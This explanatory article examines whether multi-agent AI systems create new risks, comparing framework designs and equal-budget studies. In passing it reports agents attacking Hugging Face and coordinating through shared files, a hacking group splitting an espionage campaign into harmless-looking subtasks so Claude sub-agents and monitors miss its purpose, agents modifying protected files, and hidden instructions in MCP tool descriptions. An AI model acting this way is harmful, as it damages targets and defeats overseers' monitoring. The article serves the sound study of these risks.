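# Whether multi-agent AI systems change risk or only engineering practice

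## What a multi-agent AI system is, and what it would mean to change risk

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents, each built on a language model, that affect one another's work on a task. Companies use such systems to search the web, write software and look for security flaws, all of which a single agent can also do. People disagree about whether grouping agents creates abilities or dangers that one capable model would lack, or is only another way to organise software. The disagreement intensified after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

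A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and carries out the actions it proposes. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides each turn of the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. For example, if the task is to find out why a web page loads slowly, the model might propose a speed test. The software runs the test and returns the result to the model as new text, and the model proposes the next step.

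That text piles up, but a model can read only a limited amount at one time, called its context. Its answers can also get worse as the context fills. Programmers therefore have the software store earlier results and feed the model summaries, as the computer scientist Cal Newport explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. The software around the models, called the framework, starts agents, passes messages between them, grants permissions and stops runs. Two agents that use the same model and framework differ only in what their contexts contain.

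### A support request handled by one agent and by three

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a customer who tells a shop that a product they ordered isn't working to show what changes when a second agent joins. With one agent, the model uses a tool to look up the order and gets back more than 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of past purchases and shipping details. All of that stays in the context while the model tries to diagnose the fault, though almost none of it helps.

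The same work can be split between agents. A support agent talks to the customer and asks a lookup agent about the order. The lookup agent reads the whole history in its own context and sends back the 50 to 100 tokens that the support agent needs, such as the order's status and date. The guide's example has only these two agents, but the guide recommends a separate checker elsewhere, so this example adds a third agent. It receives the proposed fix and a list of criteria, tries the fix out, and reports whether it works. The same model can run all three agents.

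The support agent's context stays short, and the checker does not need to know how anyone arrived at the fix. But each handoff can lose information. If the history showed that the customer had returned the same product twice before, and the lookup agent left that out of its summary, the support agent has no way to know about it. In Anthropic's tests, teams of agents also typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, because several agents read the same material, write messages to one another and summarise their results. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, writing, testing and reviewing code, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

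### Copies, teams and strangers

People use "multi-agent" for at least three situations, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

Sometimes one model calls copies of itself. When the main loop reaches a long step, it starts a secondary loop with an empty context, waits for the answer and carries on. The secondary loop can start loops of its own. Newport argues that a "swarm" of this kind is better described as a "prompt management strategy". That description is fair here because the copies have one owner and one overall task, and each exists only to keep clutter out of another's context.

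A company may also build a standing team of agents. Reid and colleagues use the example of an insurer that runs its claims through several agents, each with its own tools and duties. The agents may run for months, and their duties may conflict, since settling claims quickly and catching fraud will sometimes require opposite actions. Still, the insurer controls them all. It can read all the messages, rewrite the instructions and switch the whole system off.

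Nobody can see and stop everything when agents with different owners meet on the open internet. If a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's agent, each owner can see and stop only half of the exchange. Reid and colleagues place shared marketplaces between this case and that of a single company. In a shared marketplace, the owners have agreed on rules, but each has given up control over the whole. Reid and colleagues mainly argue that each step away from a single owner removes some of the deploying organisation's controls.

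Real systems can change category. Newport corrected his account on 1 September 2026, after learning that OpenAI had been running many hundreds of separate loops on the same servers when the July attack began. Those agents had one owner, and nobody had designed them as a team, but they became one by leaving messages for each other in shared files. The definition of a multi-agent system therefore depends on whether the agents affect one another's work, regardless of whether anyone intended them to.

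### What "changes risk" could mean

The sentence "multi-agent systems change risk" can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

The capability claim is that coordination lets a system do harmful things that one model cannot do. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn of groups that develop dangerous capabilities no individual member has. For example, an attack on a company's network might need both a weak password found by one agent and an unpatched server found by another. Showing that a single agent can complete a given attack with the same resources would refute the claim for that attack.

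The interaction claim concerns harm that occurs when agents affect one another but not when each runs alone. Agents that are individually unremarkable can cause such an interaction harm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An agent alone on that system would have had no other agents to compete with for capacity.

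The scale claim is that teams cause harms a single agent could also cause, but faster, more cheaply, or in a form that is harder to supervise. The effect on supervision is the least obvious. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson describes how a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to other Claude agents. This worked because each sub-agent had a separate context, without the text that would have revealed the campaign's purpose. A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time has the same blind spot.

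Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, make a related distinction between old failures that interaction makes more or less common and new failures. Each claim has different practical consequences. If the capability claim holds, a developer who tests a model alone before release will underestimate what customers can do with it. If only the interaction claim holds, tests of the lone model measure its abilities correctly but miss the accidents. If only the scale claim holds, existing tests cover the right harms but rely on outdated assumptions about an attacker's time and money.

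### The comparison that separates coordination from numbers

To find out what coordination does, a researcher has to compare the team with one agent working alone and with the same number of agents working without communication. All three must have equal compute, time and permissions, as far as possible.

The need for the second comparison follows from simple arithmetic. If one agent solves a task with probability *p*, and *N* agents try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

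$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a single agent's chance of solving a task, *p*, is 10%, the chance that at least one of ten separate agents solves it is about 65%. Suppose a team of ten agents that exchange messages solves the task 60% of the time. The team is six times as likely to succeed as a single agent, but less likely than ten agents that don't communicate. Running *N* separate agents and keeping the best result is called best-of-*N*. The coordination gain is the team's score minus the best-of-*N* score on the same budget, which in this example is about minus five percentage points.

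The same formula applies to accidents. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something destructive on a task, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent agents does so is about 63%. This is a reason to worry about running a thousand agents, but it isn't evidence about the effects of interaction between them.

The formula often overstates how well best-of-*N* works. It assumes independent attempts, but agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for a branch of code. If all the agents fail in the same way, the tenth attempt adds little. Best-of-*N* also needs some way to recognise the best result. An automatic check can do that for a mathematical proof, and an attacker knows a break-in has worked by getting in, but someone has to judge an essay or a business plan. *Test-Time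 Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that best-of-*N* soon stops improving even on tasks where a program can score every attempt. With a budget of 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Both sides used the same number of agents, so the result is a coordination gain in the strict sense, which a comparison with a single agent could not have shown.

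Comparisons between single agents and teams need as much care over equal compute, or a matched budget, as over the number of agents. Anthropic's 2025 post reports that a lead agent with several helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites the figure as an example of parallel work helping models solve harder tasks. But Anthropic did not hold the budgets equal. By its general figures, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The post concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Coordination may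 account for some of the 90.2% gain, but Anthropic's comparison cannot separate its effect from that of using more tokens.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue on theoretical grounds that a single agent that used its context perfectly would do at least as well as a team. Messages between agents are derived from text that a single agent could have read in full, so they can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, which is where Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up. They matched budgets by "thinking tokens", the tokens a model generates for intermediate reasoning, and did not count the tokens in prompts. This favours teams if money is the concern, since a prompt read by several agents has to be paid for several times.

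Matching a team's compute can also conflict with matching its time. A single agent given the whole token budget of a ten-agent team matches the team on compute but may take ten times as long. Ten agents that don't communicate can match it on both. Comparing the team with the single agent therefore mainly tests whether a task is beyond one model at all, while comparing it with the ten separate agents tests whether communication helps when time is limited.

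Permissions are easier to overlook. If the shop's lookup agent can read customer records and its support agent can send email, the lone agent in the comparison needs both permissions. Otherwise the test measures the effect of different access. An experiment in Anthropic's 2026 post shows how such a difference can distort a result. Researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws on 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 on 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. However, the separate agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's finds were outside it. When the researchers counted only flaws in the core, the two methods found roughly the same number per token. The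 group's freedom to choose where to look may well have been valuable, but the experiment can't show how much of that value came from the forum, because no separate agents had the same freedom.

For interaction harms, a proper comparison stops the agents from messaging each other and gives each one its own copy of the environment, so that nothing one agent does can affect another. Blocking messages alone is not enough, because agents can also interact through a shared environment. The agents that flooded the job system did so through the system itself, without a forum or messages.

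### Where opinion divides

Newport and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown see multi-agent systems mainly as a way to use more compute, though Newport's view concerns the everyday case of a model calling copies of itself. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Brown gave the use of many agents less than a tenth of the credit for a mathematical result that OpenAI obtained with 10,000 of them. Hammond and colleagues see a new class of hazard. So does Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published their report, and who argues that a group can lack the safety properties its members have. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the answer depends on the task and how it is divided. Teams consistently do better when irrelevant material crowds a context, when work splits into independent parts, or when one agent would have to juggle too many tools or roles, but elsewhere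 the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefits. Some of these views address different questions, since Brown's remark concerns the capability claim and much of Anderson's case concerns the interaction claim. The direct disagreement is about attacks. Anderson accepts Anthropic's finding that the group and the separate agents performed equally well per token, but replies that searching code is an easy case for separate agents, because whichever agent reads a file can find a flaw in it. He expects that in a live attack, parallel agents could take more actions before the defenders respond, and one agent's discovery could help another know what to look for.

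## How agent frameworks differ in practice

Anderson's argument about attacks assumes that one agent's discovery can reach another in time to help. The framework determines whether it can. Most frameworks use one of five designs or a mix of two. The designs differ mainly in how much a developer decides before the run and how much the models decide during it.

### Five designs

Models have the least to decide in a fixed pipeline, where the developer sets the roles and their order in advance. A pipeline for market reports might have a researcher, an analyst and a writer. The framework copies the researcher's output into the analyst's context, then passes the analyst's output to the writer. No agent can skip a step or send work back. CrewAI, an open-source framework, runs agents in sequence like this by default, though it also has a mode with a manager. MetaGPT, an older research system, also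 uses a fixed pipeline. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes how MetaGPT gives each agent a professional duty and uses standard procedures to check the results between steps.

A graph with shared state allows branches and loops. The developer defines the steps and the conditions for moving between them. For example, the run might return to the coding step if the tests fail and go on to review if they pass. Every step reads from and writes to one shared record, called the state, with fields such as the request, the draft and the test results. LangGraph, made by LangChain, is a widely used library for building these graphs. It can save the state after each step, so a developer can pause the run for a person's approval, resume it after a crash, or see what each step changed. Microsoft's Agent Framework, announced in October 2025 as the successor to the company's AutoGen and Semantic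 Kernel kits, also lets developers build such graphs.

In an orchestrator-worker setup, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task during the run and writes a brief for each part. The framework starts a worker for each brief, and each worker uses its tools and sends back a result. The orchestrator then merges the results or assigns more work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, calls its workers subagents. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them for side tasks that would flood the main conversation with search results or logs. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of a programmer who is adding a feature to a large codebase and uses a subagent to find out how the existing code handles logins. Like the lookup agent in the previous section, a subagent returns only a summary. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for developers, lets one agent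 call another in the same way, but it also allows a handoff, in which the second agent takes over the conversation and the first drops out.

In a flat team, no agent assigns work. Each agent takes a task from a shared board and can read what the others post. Claude Code's agent teams come close to this design but have a lead session, which starts the teammates and sets up a task list, as Osmani explains in *Claude Code Swarms*. The teammates claim new tasks as they finish old ones, and they can message one another directly. Anthropic's *agent teams* recommends such a team over subagents when the agents need to share findings and challenge each other. Users have to enable the feature through an experimental setting.

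In the fifth design, the model organises the agents. The framework supplies tools for starting and messaging agents, and the model decides how many to start and what each should do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models have such a setting, called Ultra, which thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, places one step above the highest single-agent setting. The newsletter One Useful Thing gives an example from the later GPT-6 Astra. The model started three agents when the newsletter's author asked for ideas for a post, to be judged from several points of view, and thirteen when the author sketched three teams in a few sentences.

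### The designs compared

The table gives the usual form of each design. Individual products vary, and a developer can change many of the entries.

| | Fixed pipeline | Graph with shared state | Orchestrator with workers | Flat team | Self-organising models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the work | The developer, in advance | The developer, with branches chosen during the run | The orchestrator | The agents, by claiming tasks | The models, which also choose how many agents to start |
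| What each agent sees | The previous step's output | The fields its step reads | Its own brief | The board and its own work | What other agents pass on |
| How messages travel | Forward only | Through the shared state | Between each worker and the orchestrator | By the board or directly | Directly, in groups the models form |
| Who holds permissions | Each role, as the developer sets them | Each step, as the developer sets them | Workers, often with all the orchestrator's tools | Usually all agents alike | Usually all agents, from the first one |
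| What stops a run | The last step | An end point or a step limit | The orchestrator's judgement or a turn limit | An empty task list, a time limit or a person | The models' judgement or a budget limit |
| What is logged | Each step's output | The state after each step | Briefs and summaries, with workers' details kept apart | The board, the messages and each agent's record | One record per agent, with no single record of the plan |

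Default permissions affect safety because many developers never change them. In Claude Code, a subagent inherits every tool its parent has unless the developer lists the tools it may use, according to brewpirate's *Agents Overview*, an unofficial copy of the product's documentation. A subagent that only needs to read files may therefore also be able to delete them. Permissions can also change when a developer reuses a subagent in a team. A subagent's definition can list the outside services it may use, but jc-aiwiki's *agent teams*, a set of unofficial notes, reports that Claude Code ignores that list when the agent joins a team. Teammates instead load all of the project's services, as alexop.dev describes.

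Stopping a run also affects safety. A pipeline ends by itself. In an agent team, a user can open any teammate's session, read everything it has done and interrupt it, as claudefa.st's *agent teams controls* explains. That works for five agents, but nobody can watch a thousand, so a large team needs a limit that the framework enforces. It also needs a way to stop all the agents at once, because if only one is stopped, the others keep working with whatever it has already sent them.

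Investigators need logs to reconstruct what happened. A graph that saves its state leaves a single ordered record. When a Claude Code team shuts down, the clean-up command deletes the team's configuration and all its task files, according to alexop.dev, so an investigator needs a copy made beforehand to find out which agent claimed which task. Message logs alone aren't enough, because agents that edit the same project can also affect one another through its files.

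Limiting what each agent sees lowers cost, because a short context uses fewer tokens. It also affects safety. In the GTG-1002 campaign, short contexts kept the sub-agents from seeing what their work was for. Message routing affects safety too, because a monitor placed at an orchestrator can read all the traffic between agents, but has to look in many places if agents message each other directly. Who splits the work mostly affects cost and quality, but it also changes how much a tester can check beforehand, because a pipeline has one route while a self-organising model may form a different team each time.

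### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two protocols let agents connect to things that their framework's developers did not build. Neither is a framework, and either can work with any of the five designs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, specifies how an agent connects to its tools. A small program called a server provides access to a database, a calendar or some other service. When an agent framework connects, the server sends a list of tools, with a name, a description and an input format for each. The framework adds this list to the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the framework passes the request to the server and returns the result as text. Connecting ten agent products to twenty services could take 200 separate connectors without a common format, but takes thirty with one.

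Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, covers connections between agents. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, address and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task. The receiving agent reports whether it is working, needs more information, has finished or has failed, and returns any files it has produced. Neither agent has to reveal its context, tools or underlying model. The protocol therefore suits agents with different owners, such as the buyer's and seller's agents in the previous section. It also suits what Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* calls multi-provider swarms, which combine agents from different AI companies. Pathways AI expects these soon and thinks they may behave in more complex ways than today's swarms.

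MCP and A2A standardise the form of a request but don't establish whether it should be trusted. An MCP server's tool descriptions go straight into the model's context, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. An A2A card is an agent's description of itself and may be false.

### Two tasks worked through two designs

Suppose an investor wants to know which of 100 companies changed how they count revenue, and each company's annual report is 50,000 tokens long, for a total of 5 million tokens. An orchestrator can write one brief that defines what counts as a change and sets a format for the answer, then give ten workers ten reports each. If the workers send back 200 tokens per report, the orchestrator has only 20,000 tokens to read. If a worker misreads one report, only that company's line in the answer is affected.

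In a flat team, the ten agents claim reports from the board and post the same 200-token summaries there. If all ten read every post, they read 200,000 tokens in total, or 4% of the tokens needed to read the reports. With 100 agents, they would read 2 million tokens, or 40%. The board also lets an agent that notices companies burying the change in a particular footnote tell the others where to look. But the reports do not depend on one another, so either design works. A hundred agents that never communicated would also work, with a program to collect their answers.

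Suppose a shop's program stores prices in dollars, and the owner wants it to use whole cents instead. The code for checkout, tax, refunds and invoices all handles prices, and each part calls the others. The orchestrator gives each part to a worker. The checkout worker changes its code to send prices in cents. The tax worker also switches to cents, but it assumes that prices still arrive in dollars and multiplies them by 100. Each part passes its own tests, but when the orchestrator combines them, the shop charges tax on $1,999 for an item that costs $19.99. The orchestrator could have told every worker which unit to use when passing prices, but it would have needed to foresee this problem and similar ones with rounding, discounts and refunds.

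A flat team can deal with surprises sooner, because the checkout agent can announce its choice as soon as it makes it. But the tax agent may have announced the opposite choice a minute earlier, and neither has the authority to overrule the other. Any agent that reads the board late will build on the wrong version. In both designs, the remedy is for one agent to settle the shared decisions first while the work that depends on them waits. The more the parts depend on one another, the more often the owner pays for several agents that together work no faster than one.

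### The dispute of June 2025

This difference between tasks explains a well-known disagreement. On 12 June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* by Walden Yan. A day later, Anthropic published a post about its multi-agent research system.

Yan argued that every action an agent takes contains decisions it never states, and that agents which cannot see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones. In his example, two sub-agents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One might make a background in the style of Super Mario while the other makes a bird that matches neither the background nor the original game. Sending both the original request wouldn't help, because the conflict arises from choices they make as they work. Yan advised developers to use one agent with one continuous context. For tasks too long for that, he suggested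 adding a second model that compresses the history into its main events and decisions.

Anthropic described a lead agent that plans a search, starts several subagents to pursue different parts of it at once, and combines what they find. The company had run into problems like Yan's when subagents given vague briefs repeated one another's searches or misunderstood their tasks. It responded by giving each subagent a clear goal, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its part of the work. But Anthropic also warned in the post that tasks with many dependencies were a poor fit, and that most coding work had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did.

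The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggested, because Anthropic was describing a task in which agents mostly read, while Yan was describing one in which agents write things that must fit together. Both also thought that agents in 2025 coordinated poorly. Since then, developers have built frameworks that manage dependencies explicitly, and at least one company has trained its models to work with other agents.

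### Cursor's attempt to rebuild SQLite

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, applied a large team of agents to the kind of work Yan had warned about. In an early 2026 experiment, the agents built a web browser from scratch, which worked as a demonstration but fell far short of finished software. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes the redesigned system and its test, which was to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents worked only from the 835-page manual, without access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the program itself or the internet.

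Cursor's design is an orchestrator with workers, repeated at several levels. Planner agents split the goal into parts and may hand those parts to other planners. Worker agents write all the code and do no planning, so low-level detail doesn't fill the planners' context. Lin suspects that this use of context, more than parallel work, explains why the system can scale.

Many of Cursor's changes address conflicts between decisions. In the old system, two planners sometimes built the same thing in different ways without knowing about each other. Cursor now instructs planners to make design decisions themselves and never to give the same question to two branches. Agents record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision links to the document. If two planners still contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the result propagates through the links to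 the affected code. When two workers change the same file, a neutral agent merges their changes, because workers tended to overwrite each other's work or abandon their own. Some reviewing agents read a worker's full record, some only its output, and some only the codebase.

Cursor measured progress using a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and never mentioned the suite to the agents. It ran the old and new systems with the same models for the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. The new system later reached 100% with every set of models. The two systems differed most clearly in the runs that used Grok 4.5 throughout. The old system made 68,000 changes to the code in roughly its first two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before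 Cursor paused it, while the new one had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565. The most expensive run used GPT-5.5 for every role, and its workers alone cost $9,373. The cheapest run used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to plan and the cheaper Composer 2.5 to write code, and its workers cost $411 in total. Lin concludes that a large task needs the strongest model at only a few points, such as the first division of the work and the main design choices.

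Cursor's experiment is good evidence that the framework matters, because the models stayed the same while the framework changed. It also shows that a team can complete a program with many dependencies, but not that a team was necessary. Cursor ran the models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each alone to find out what they would cost, but graded those runs only informally, and Lin expects that both would do well. The models may also have learned parts of SQLite's source code in training, since it has been public for many years, and cutting off the internet would not undo that.

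One of Cursor's changes has wider implications for safety. The agents had learned from working alongside people not to touch a program's core code, even when it needed changing. Cursor let them make focused changes outside their assigned part if they left a comment explaining why. Any code that depended on the old version then failed to build, and the agent responsible for it found the comment and adapted. This is sensible in a closed project that a compiler checks. But a framework can therefore remove a model's cautious habit, so testing the model in one framework may not predict its behaviour in another.

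### AutoSwarm's conditions for passing work on

Li and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong, give a more formal account of how to handle dependencies. AutoSwarm, their framework, assembles a team for each task and divides the work into "task units". Each unit has a goal, a responsible agent, a supervisor, an expected result and conditions for accepting it. Leaving out the notation for time, a unit *g* counts as accepted when

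$$a(g)=C(g)\wedge R(g),$$

where *C*(*g*) is true if the result meets its stated conditions, *R*(*g*) is true if the reviewer approves it, and ∧ means "and". A unit may start only if *a*(*h*) is true for every unit *h* that it depends on. In the shop example, the tax code would wait until a reviewer had accepted the decision about cents. All units that meet this condition can run at once. If every unit depends on the one before it, only one can run at a time, and the team has no advantage in speed.

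On 20 long programming tasks, AutoSwarm completed 10 to 15 percentage points more than a single agent, depending on which of three models both used. With one of those models, MiniMax-M3, AutoSwarm met the new requirements 22.5 points more often, but it also modified protected files more often, which a score based only on completed requirements would not show.

Li and colleagues also compared several arrangements on 117 crafting problems from a Minecraft simulator, all using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. A single agent solved 60.7%, agents working in parallel without messages solved 70.1%, and AutoSwarm solved 74.4%. Three simpler arrangements did worse than the single agent: group discussion (39.3%), a coordinator (48.7%), and a coordinator combined with an exchange between members (52.1%). Ordinary communication therefore lowered the score, while the carefully managed communication in AutoSwarm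 raised it. Without the supervisors' review, AutoSwarm's score fell to 61.5%, close to that of the single agent.

The comparison that best isolates the effect of coordination is between AutoSwarm and agents that did not exchange messages. AutoSwarm led by 4.3 points, or five problems out of 117, in a single run. The arrangements shared a model and an effort setting but may not have used the same number of tokens. This is weak evidence that coordination helped, and the lead is much smaller than AutoSwarm's 14-point lead over a single agent. OpenAI's own Ultra mode, which lets the model organise its own team, solved two fewer problems than the single agent. That difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that Ultra mode helped on this task.

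### Training models to cooperate

OpenAI has built part of the coordination into the model itself. Noam Brown explained in interviews, summarised by Understanding AI, that the company sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents. The models get tools for messaging one another, and the training encourages them to achieve goals together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown said cooperation was very difficult to train, and he credited the improvement mainly to more general and powerful models. He gave few details of the training method, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

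Noam Brown uses several agents to save time. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model usually gives better answers when it thinks for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for one. He describes using many agents as a way to do the same thinking in parallel. He considers this less efficient than using a single agent, because no agent has all the context. According to 许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese summary of the interview, he also expects losses from communication and repeated work, but finds that the agents can set up their own division of labour, review and hierarchy.

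OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, announced in September 2026, shows how little outside structure such agents need. One Useful Thing reports that the agents worked in a few groups, that the company changed their direction once, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex carried the best ideas between groups. Within each group, the agents exchanged ideas on their own. They sent about 2.7 million messages, and Patel puts their total use at 130 billion tokens. That is roughly one message per 48,000 tokens, so the agents did most of their work between messages.

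One Useful Thing drops its earlier expectation that companies would need years of careful design to organise agents. A smaller experiment with newer models gives reason to doubt the new view. Researchers asked 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft in three hours. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the agents gave up many of their early plans and turned to bureaucracy. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. Mathematics has clear goals and lets agents check their progress, while "a thriving civilisation" gives them little to check against, which may explain some of the difference.

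Trained cooperation matters for safety because it makes agents' behaviour depend less on the framework's design. In the first four designs, a developer can read the code to see which agents are supposed to interact. But agents trained to cooperate may need only a place to leave text for one another, as OpenAI's agents did with shared files in July. This training may also spread beyond large companies. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is a public example of training small models to communicate, which takes about five hours on two specialised chips and costs roughly $50.

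## One agent or several on the same budget

Training can make agents cooperate more smoothly, but a developer still needs to know whether several agents do better than one agent given the same total number of tokens. Researchers first studied this with small groups of chatbots that debated one another. The early results overstated the benefit because the groups used several times as much compute as the single agents they beat.

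### Debate and role-play in 2023 and 2024

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. An early paper on the method, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), reported better results on six tasks than single-model methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Papers on role-play systems such as MetaGPT also reported gains over single models.

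Suppose a question takes 500 tokens and an answer takes another 500, so that one attempt uses 1,000. Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten attempts, or 10,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds another 10,000. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the general formula. A debate between *K* agents over *T* rounds uses as many tokens as

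$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. In the example, *r* is one half and *k* is 20. A fair opponent for this debate is therefore 20 separate attempts, or about 13 if tokens the model reads cost a fifth as much as tokens it writes.

The simplest way to combine separate attempts is to take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that debate did significantly worse than a majority vote over the same number of answers. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, the gain over a single attempt came from voting rather than discussion. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a five-agent debate 71.5%. A vote over the five answers the agents gave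 before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion used more tokens and lowered accuracy by about three points.

A simple model in *PACE* shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Average accuracy falls whenever it is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the threshold is 75%, so a group that starts out 80% accurate gets worse with each round. Real agents also respond to how many others disagree with them, which the model leaves out. Still, *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found a similar pattern on one set of questions, where adding rounds lowered accuracy, although adding agents helped.

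More recent experiments with small models gave similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers 23 models, debate beat a single attempt by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests. It did no better than a vote of nine separate attempts, although it used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also found no clear difference between debate and a vote of separate attempts on the same number of tokens, but both beat a single long chain of reasoning. On school mathematics problems, for example, one small model scored 88.9% with a long chain and 93.7% with debate.

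*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found no clear benefit from assigning agents the roles of planner, executor and critic. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher than a single agent, a difference well within the noise. When the team used two to three times as much compute as the single agent, it only tied.

### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela's point that a message cannot carry more information about a question than the text it was made from is a basic result in information theory, called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much reading *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The inequality is

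$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M).$$

Suppose one agent reads a 50-page lease and sends a half-page summary to a second agent, which must decide whether the tenant may sublet. The second agent cannot recover the relevant clause if the summary leaves it out, and even if the clause is included, it knows no more than a single agent that read the whole lease. The single agent could also write the same summary for itself and reason exactly as the second agent would, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's. Each further summary of a summary can lose more information but cannot restore any.

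The argument assumes that the single agent has all the text that the team uses to write its messages. A worker that searches the web or runs a program brings in new text, so its report can contain information the lead agent has never seen. But a single agent with the same permissions could run the same search, so this exception matters only when the team has more access or does more searching.

The inequality also concerns only information, not the work of using it. A question that asks for the product of two ten-digit numbers contains all the information needed to answer it, yet a model may still get it wrong. Extra attempts, including those made through discussion, can help even though they add no information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore points out that the theorem cannot show whether debate or voting is better on equal tokens, which only experiments can show.

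The argument is weakest when a single agent reads its context badly, which Tran and Kiela represent by replacing *C* with a degraded version. Under the inequality, a message cannot carry more information than *C*, but it may carry more than the degraded version. A good summary of the lease could help an agent that would have overlooked the clause in 50 pages.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) work out when this happens. In their example, an agent checks a long ledger, one transaction at a time. With a nearly empty context, it fails on about 1% of transactions. As the context fills, the failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Passing the work to a fresh agent resets the failure rate but adds about a 2% risk of losing something important. Splitting the work is worthwhile once the errors it avoids outweigh those the handoffs add.

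Those numbers are illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also measured both effects for one model on a ledger task. They predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at about ten transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but they didn't test near the predicted crossover. A single agent that cleared its context and continued from its own notes would make the same tradeoff, so the result is stronger evidence for clearing context than for using several agents.

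### The equal-token experiment

In April 2026, Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They used two question sets, FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue, and four main models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents had no tools. A single agent could use the whole thinking budget in one call, while a team had to divide the same budget among its members.

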